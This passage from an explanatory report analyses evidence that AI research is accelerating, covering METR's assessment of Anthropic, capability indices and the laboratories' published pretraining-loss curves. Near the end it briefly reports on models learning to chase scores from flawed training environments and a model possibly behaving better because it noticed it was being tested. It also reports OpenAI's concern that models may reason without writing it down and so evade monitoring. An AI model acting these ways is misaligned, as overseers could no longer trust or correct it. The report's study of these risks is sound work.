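Several other accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The candidates included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A hyperbola and a straight line can give similar predictions over six months but imply very different capabilities a few years later.

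The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known it was coming. Epoch adds that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models. If this explanation is right, AI progress in general sped up by less than the 90% on the index. But the WeirdML series may be too short to show a real acceleration.

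### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one developer using data that outsiders normally can't see. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team did not test the unreleased models itself.

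METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the same figures.

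The interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Someone who reads only the interval would rule out a 10% acceleration, even though that is the central estimate of one of the alternative fits.

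When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Other companies' models can affect Anthropic's scores on such an index because they help determine how difficult each benchmark is. METR suggested that the main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Under the first explanation, 1.4 is closer to the truth, but 1.9 may be the better figure if other companies' tuning distorts the pooled index.

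Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's own staff did not agree about AI's share.

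Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, its key intermediate measures or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

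### A jump at Mythos or a lasting change

The acceleration could be a single jump from when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models above its Opus line. If a company normally gains 15 points a year, a 10-point jump halfway through a year would double that year's fitted slope, but the following year's models would improve at the old pace.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone allow this reading, although he was always sceptical of it. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding more unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump. Its data suit this question better than a list of public releases because METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could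 use them, which can be months before public release.

Capabilities may have jumped and also started improving faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, which also matched the data quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when the change was delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos to give researchers time to benefit from it. A jump would therefore reduce the lasting acceleration but not eliminate it.

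| Analysis of Anthropic's models | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate with fewer unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and change of slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, same but with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

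The mix of model families can also distort the slope. In dprkay's redrawn graphs, recent Opus models improve by about 35 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. The Opus models may be catching up partly because Anthropic can now distil Mythos into them. A line fitted to both families would then combine catch-up with frontier progress.

Scores from more models should show whether the change was a one-time jump or a faster pace. If scores jumped by 10 points and nothing else changed, new models will stay about 10 points above the old trend. If the pace instead rose from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, new models should be 14 points above the old trend in October 2026 and 21 points above it in April 2027.

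### Reasoning training that reached Anthropic late

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. In this account, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the first change, it may also have caused the second, with Anthropic adopting it a year or so later. On this view, each company sped up once, which would explain why the frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace.

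Epoch AI's published scores support the first part of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and then by nearly 18 a year until GPT-5. Anthropic's rose by 11 or 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then by 13 a year until September 2025. These figures show no sign that Anthropic's pace doubled in 2024, though the comparisons use only the first and last model in each period, and the interval for Claude 2 is nearly 20 points wide.

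The second part is harder to reconcile with the dates. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher than the best Claude model of the previous October, but Anthropic's best score rose by less than 5 points over the next seven months. Anthropic was therefore using reasoning training well before its pace doubled. The explanation from nostalgebraist can be right only if Anthropic waited until later in 2025 to use this training on a large scale, and there is no public record of when it did.

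A change like this might last only a year or two. Matheus Popst, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that laboratories are quickly scaling up compute-intensive methods from very low starting points. Suppose reinforcement learning goes from 1% of a company's training compute to 50% in two years. Its compute rises 50-fold even if total compute stays the same, but after that its share can at most double. Progress would then slow even if researchers still had new ideas. This explanation is consistent with METR's finding that total training compute did not start growing faster.

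### How pooling developers hides and creates breaks

An index of the best available model follows one company at a time, so it can miss a change at any company that isn't in the lead. If Anthropic's pace doubles while its models are still behind OpenAI's, the index won't show the change until Anthropic takes the lead. An analyst would then date the change to that point, perhaps a year after whatever caused it.

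Pooling can also produce a break when no company has sped up. Suppose one company starts at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while another starts at 95 and gains 20. The second company takes the lead after six months, and the frontier's pace doubles. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3–4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×. As Anthropic's share of the total grows, the combined growth rate rises towards 10×, even if neither company's own rate changes.

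Averaging over companies blurs the dates when their pace changed. If five companies each double their pace in a different year, the average pace rises by a fifth of its original value each year. This looks like a gradual speed-up across the industry, although each company sped up suddenly. Testing companies separately avoids this problem but leaves only a few models in each series.

### Whether AI assistance caused the change

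Most of the argument about Anthropic's acceleration concerns whether AI is now speeding up AI research. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments when an idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR gave these answers little weight.

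The dates suggest AI assistance did not start the acceleration. Popst argues that the change in the Epoch index came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. METR also thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026, so nostalgebraist could be right about how Anthropic's acceleration began and METR could be right about what sustains it.

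A comparison with OpenAI would help separate the explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should show a second acceleration as its researchers start to use better AI agents. If late reasoning training is the main cause, OpenAI should show no second acceleration. Failing to find one would not rule out AI assistance, though, because OpenAI's gains from scaling up reasoning training might fade at the same time as AI assistance starts to help.

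Records of how each laboratory divided its training compute would be more informative, because they would show whether Anthropic's pace rose as it devoted a larger share to reinforcement learning and fell back when that share stopped growing. Pretraining loss could also help, since reasoning training should hardly affect it.

Experiments can measure AI assistance directly. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

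Random assignment makes the pilot much better evidence of cause than a poll, but it covers only one task, and progress also depends on compute for experiments. With the one-third weight on labour that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, making all research labour 1.8 times as fast would raise total research input by only about 20%. That 20% reflects only the newer model's advantage over Opus 4.6, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed.

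### From a faster index to faster algorithms

A capability index rises with both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose its pace is proportional to $c + a$, where $c$ and $a$ are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the index becomes $m$ times as fast while compute growth changes from $c$ to $c'$, algorithmic efficiency must now grow at

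$$a' = m(c + a) - c'.$$

The table starts from compute growth of 5× a year and algorithmic progress of 3× a year.

| Index pace relative to before | Algorithmic progress if compute still grows 5× a year | Algorithmic progress if compute now grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| 1.4 | 8.9× | 4.4× |
| 1.9 | 34× | 17× |
| 2.9 | 515× | 257× |

If compute growth rose to 10× a year and the index sped up by only 10%, algorithmic progress must have slowed. If the index instead sped up by a factor of 1.9, the extra compute explains only part of the change. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so the middle column of the table is the relevant one for Anthropic. There is no equivalent check for the industry-wide acceleration of 2024.

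Yearly rates of 34× or 515× are hard to take literally. They depend on the assumption that a given increase in effective compute always raises the index by the same amount, and they include better data and tuning to benchmarks in algorithmic progress. The 3× growth rate is also a long-run estimate for pretraining. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, the logarithmic pace of algorithmic progress would have to increase by a factor of 3.2 if it started at 3× a year, or about 2.5 if it started at Ho's best guess of 10×.

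Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that if capabilities improve twice as fast without extra compute growth, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because ideas get harder to find, and finds it surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported.

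The match depends heavily on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour has a weight of one-third, its speed-up must be the cube of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The poll therefore provides little independent support for the twofold estimate.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

The difference between a 1.5-fold and a twofold acceleration matters because Anthropic uses a twofold acceleration as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

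In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured further improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

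In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

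No measurement here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the choice of baseline alone could change the ratio by more than that difference. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best model improved by about 12.5 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, but by 15 points in the first twelve months of that period. A new pace of 25 points a year would be 2.0 times the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest year. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, so the right baseline may depend on whether twelve months counts as sustained. EconoTimes notes that unusually slow earlier growth at Anthropic could have raised METR's estimate.

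The requirement about causes is just as hard to apply. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly attributable". A threshold that triggers precautions while the estimate is still uncertain, for example when a twofold acceleration is well within the plausible range, would better suit the quality of the evidence.

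### Measurement is getting harder

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published results for public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons and added other tests of skills that matter for AI research. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to find out where they fail. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

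Errors in those estimates affect the newest models most. If people needed only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the horizons that depend on those tasks would be about half as long. This would remove one doubling, or about three to four months of progress at recent rates, from the end of the series. Older models' scores would not change, so the recent slope would fall and an apparent acceleration could disappear.

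Time horizons also exclude much of what researchers do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. METR also doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

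The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that the acceleration on coding and mathematics has not carried over fully to choosing good research questions. But when every model fails a task, as in the evaluation-design test, nobody can use it to calculate a rate of progress or tell whether that rate has changed.

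## Reading the laboratories' own pretraining loss records

Pretraining loss avoids this problem. Analysts can measure a base model's loss on any text, however hard, and no model predicts text perfectly, so they can use the same test for old and new models. But laboratories kept their loss figures secret until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published theirs.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

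In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text, though he admits that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress.

The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had already used this kind of text for GPT-4.5 and deliberately kept it out of the training data.

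According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical probability a model gives the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

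The ratio depends heavily on which period sets the earlier pace. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 over the next two years, up to o3. The 0.022 figure averages the fast period and the nearly flat one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

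The one exception in the flat stretch was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that reached 0.876 in February 2025. Counting only record-setting models gives a fall of about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The fall still accelerates, but the increase is fourfold and starts a year earlier.

### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

Suppose loss depends on effective compute $C_{\text{eff}}$ as

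$$L = E + K\,C_{\text{eff}}^{-\gamma},$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss and $K$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If the logarithm of effective compute grows by $g$ a year, loss falls at a yearly rate of

$$\gamma g\,(L - E).$$

This rate shrinks as $L$ approaches $E$, so steady growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten. OpenAI's curve steepened.

For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, $g$ must have risen more than 7.1-fold, because the gap between loss and $E$ was smaller in 2026. The exponent $\gamma$ cancels out of this calculation. With typical losses of 0.92 before the break and 0.82 after it, the required increase is 8-fold if $E$ is zero and about 9-fold if $E$ is 0.5.

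$g$ can't have increased eightfold if growth before 2026 followed the usual trends. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 15× a year before 2026 (5× from compute and 3× from algorithms), it would now be growing by a factor of 2.6 billion a year. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, the new rate would be about 26×, which is fast but possible. The slow growth before 2026 therefore needs explaining at least as much as the faster growth that followed.

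Several things could have produced the bend, and they lead to different expectations about later models.

| Explanation | What to expect next | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI put more compute into each pretraining run | The fall slows when compute stops growing so fast | Pretraining compute for each model |
| Research sped up, perhaps with help from AI | The fall stays steep even at constant compute | Efficiency measured at a fixed, small scale |
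| Old research and delayed scaling arrived together | The fall slows after a few releases | When OpenAI first found each improvement and when it first used it |
| Training text became more like the test text | Loss on other kinds of text falls less | Loss on several unrelated texts |
| The measurement changed | The bend shrinks after a correction | Old models retested by the current method |

More than one of these explanations may apply. Pachocki's forecast is weak evidence against AI assistance as the main cause so far. According to overfeed.news, he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and he would be unlikely to predict that if he thought it had already happened.

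### Two years of research arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains most of the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. Industry reports also suggest that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that.

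On this account, OpenAI fixed its scaling problems, applied two years of ordinary research in one go, and then used computing capacity that it hadn't previously been able to use well. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a further scale-up. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

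Two features of the data support gw. First, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the early drop in loss in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level that a larger model had reached a year before. Second, OpenAI is still no further along than its earliest models would have suggested. If effective compute had kept growing as fast as it did from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 a year later, the scaling law would predict a loss in November 2026 of 0.67 with $E$ = 0, or 0.73 with $E$ = 0.6. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is higher, at 0.761. This check is rough because it extrapolates from two rounded figures, but the result is consistent with a company catching up after a delay.

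If gw is right, OpenAI's algorithms improved more steadily than its loss curve did, because each improvement appears in the curve only when a model first uses it. But a backlog of old research doesn't rule out faster new research, and the two look the same in the curve until the backlog runs out. The unreleased model doesn't settle the question. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it will come out. METR was therefore right to leave it out of a fit based on release dates.

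Forecasts depend heavily on which pace continues. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would enter that range in two and a half months at the recent pace, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier one. The range is also uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

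### Could the measurement have caused the bend?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

A small test set is a bigger problem for small differences than for large ones. Suppose the text consists of 1,000 independent files, and the difference in loss between two models varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.006. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be indistinguishable from sampling error, but a fall of 0.14 would be far too large to be explained by it. OpenAI could check this by resampling its files and publishing confidence intervals, without revealing any code.

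Tokenizers are a more serious concern for the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this text, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and much of the flat stretch would disappear. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026. Another tokenizer change could explain the whole drop from 0.90 to 0.76 only if it made tokens 16% shorter.

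The standard correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes} \times \ln 2}.$$

OpenAI has all the numbers it needs for this.

Changes in training data are the hardest possibility to dismiss. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, whether or not it is better at anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Such a gain is real and counts as algorithmic progress on the usual definition, but a code-only test would overstate how general it is. For this reason, Patel and Han compared training datasets using benchmarks instead of loss, even though benchmarks made their results noisier.

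Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) present *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 585 kinds of text, from the *New York Times* website to a Reddit forum on depression. They object to the assumption that a model's loss on one kind of text carries over to others. If the trend in OpenAI's loss also bent in early 2026 on fiction, legal documents and medical papers, a shift towards code would explain the bend poorly.

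Private code can also become easier to predict in ways that public benchmarks don't. If OpenAI trained later models on records of its employees' programming sessions, those records could have included fragments of the test text. If its own models wrote some of the test code, newer models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well. OpenAI could test for both problems by running every model on code that people wrote without AI help after the newest model's training ended.

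### From loss to algorithmic progress

A falling loss shows that effective compute rose. To find how much of the rise came from algorithms, an analyst also needs the training compute of each model and a reference scaling curve for the same test text. For two models with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and training compute $C_1$ and $C_2$, the efficiency gain is

$$G = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\gamma} \times \frac{C_1}{C_2}.$$

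The first factor is the growth in effective compute, and the second removes the growth in actual compute. OpenAI has published neither the compute figures nor the values of $E$ and $\gamma$. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would supply the most important missing information.

Without these numbers, the fall in loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 could correspond to almost any growth in effective compute. The table gives the implied growth for a range of assumptions. An exponent of 0.1 is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for small Transformers on ordinary text.

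| Irreducible loss $E$ | Exponent $\gamma = 0.1$ | Exponent $\gamma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6× | 31× |
| 0.5 | 79× | about 6,200× |
| 0.6 | 576× | about 330,000× |

If OpenAI used ten times as much compute for the newer model, the algorithmic gain over those two and a half years would be a tenth of each figure. Algorithms would then have got worse in the top left cell and improved by a factor of about 64 a year in the bottom right. A precise series of losses therefore doesn't give a precise rate of algorithmic progress.

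The laboratories could fill in the missing numbers with fairly little compute. A company could train a few small models of different sizes with one old recipe, measure their loss on the test text and fit $E$ and $\gamma$. The company would still have to extrapolate to frontier scale, with all the difficulties of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, but it would avoid comparing models from different developers.

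Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, in many cases much less, including models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, so some of the best models of 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute of a weaker model from the year before. This is good evidence of large efficiency gains, but it gives only a lower limit on the difference between one efficient developer and one inefficient one.

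### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic answered OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses since Claude 1. The table gives the values that 凤凰网 reports, with AECI scores where available.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 | |
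| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | Aug 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | Sep 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
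| Unreleased | Nov 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are far lower than OpenAI's because the two companies use different test texts. Only the shapes of the curves are worth comparing.

Anthropic's bend is much less clear than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

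But the second figure mixes two kinds of date, because Mythos Preview's is a public release date and the November model's is not. A base model can exist before the public sees it. The unreleased August model, for example, had about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. If Anthropic had Mythos Preview one month before releasing it, the recent pace drops to about 0.038 a year, and if it had the model three months before, to about 0.030. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss never went flat.

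Anthropic's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in late 2025. nostalgebraist attributed this to large-scale reasoning training, which would leave pretraining loss unchanged. As this explanation predicts, there is no obvious doubling in the rate at which Anthropic's pretraining loss fell. However, the table has no models between February 2025 and April 2026, a gap that covers the change, so we can't tell whether loss fell steadily over those fourteen months or dropped all at once with Mythos.

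### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first criticism of loss as a measure is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models are the clearest example. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The figures in 凤凰网 include three more models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
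|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher. o3 also scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is almost a year and a half of progress at the recent frontier pace of about 15 points a year, yet their losses barely differ. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by 10.5 points.

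Pretraining loss does not convert to index points at a stable rate either. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, better pretraining alone would have put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 178, slightly above its actual score. Adding the 22 points that o3 gained from reasoning training would put it at 200. So either the same drop in loss now adds fewer points, or the gains from pretraining and reasoning training overlap.

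Capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss curve. This is a problem for the simplest reading of the curve, because better prediction of text should make models more capable. The indices are noisy, but with a typical scatter of two points, about eight months of releases should usually be enough to show a doubling of pace.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons productively for longer can score higher on a benchmark even if its base model predicts text no better than before. The Epoch index and METR's capability index let models use output tokens flexibly, so both would include this improvement. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better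 use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, an index could rise steadily while the loss first stalled and then fell.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 well. It is less convincing about 2026, because it requires gains from token use to slow at about the time that pretraining sped up, by enough to keep the total pace nearly constant. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from token use to pretraining, but the explanation could also have been fitted to the two curves after the fact.

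Evaluators could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, OpenAI's scores should rise slowly from 2023 to 2025 and faster in 2026, matching the pace at which its loss improved. If the scores still rose steadily, another explanation would be needed. For instance, the loss might have improved mainly on the kind of code that OpenAI writes, or a ten-point gain on the index might require a larger improvement at the top of the scale than in the middle.

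### Loss as a limit on development

The laboratories published these curves because they disagree about how to slow AI development. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a particular milestone. Loss is useful for such limits because it summarises many abilities in one number and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

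It also responds to algorithmic progress, unlike limits on compute. 凤凰网 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is more than the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that figure in a single run. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of $10^{25}$, but this would offset only about one year of algorithmic progress at 10× a year.

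A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan's second criticism is that developers could easily raise their measured loss without making the finished product worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test the model on oddly formatted text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to lower a score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. A binding limit on loss would therefore also spoil it as a measure of algorithmic progress, because companies would have a reason to distort later figures, which would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

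The third criticism is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Flaws in a training environment can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments. He reports automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

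Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Kaplan calls the results preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

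He would keep using loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would test unreleased models, and a company might wait some days before using a new model for research.

Limits on loss could also make the curves harder to interpret. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a company waiting at a limit would use the time to find better training methods. Once it could proceed, it would apply them all at once, and its loss would drop steeply even if the pace of research had not changed.

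## Using dated records of individual improvements

Some public projects log each algorithmic improvement separately, with its date and its measured effect on a fixed task. Estimating progress from such a log requires no scaling law and no guesses about undisclosed compute figures. If entries are frequent enough, the log can also show a change of pace within months, whereas loss curves and capability indices reflect an improvement only when it reaches a finished model.

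### The NanoGPT speedrun

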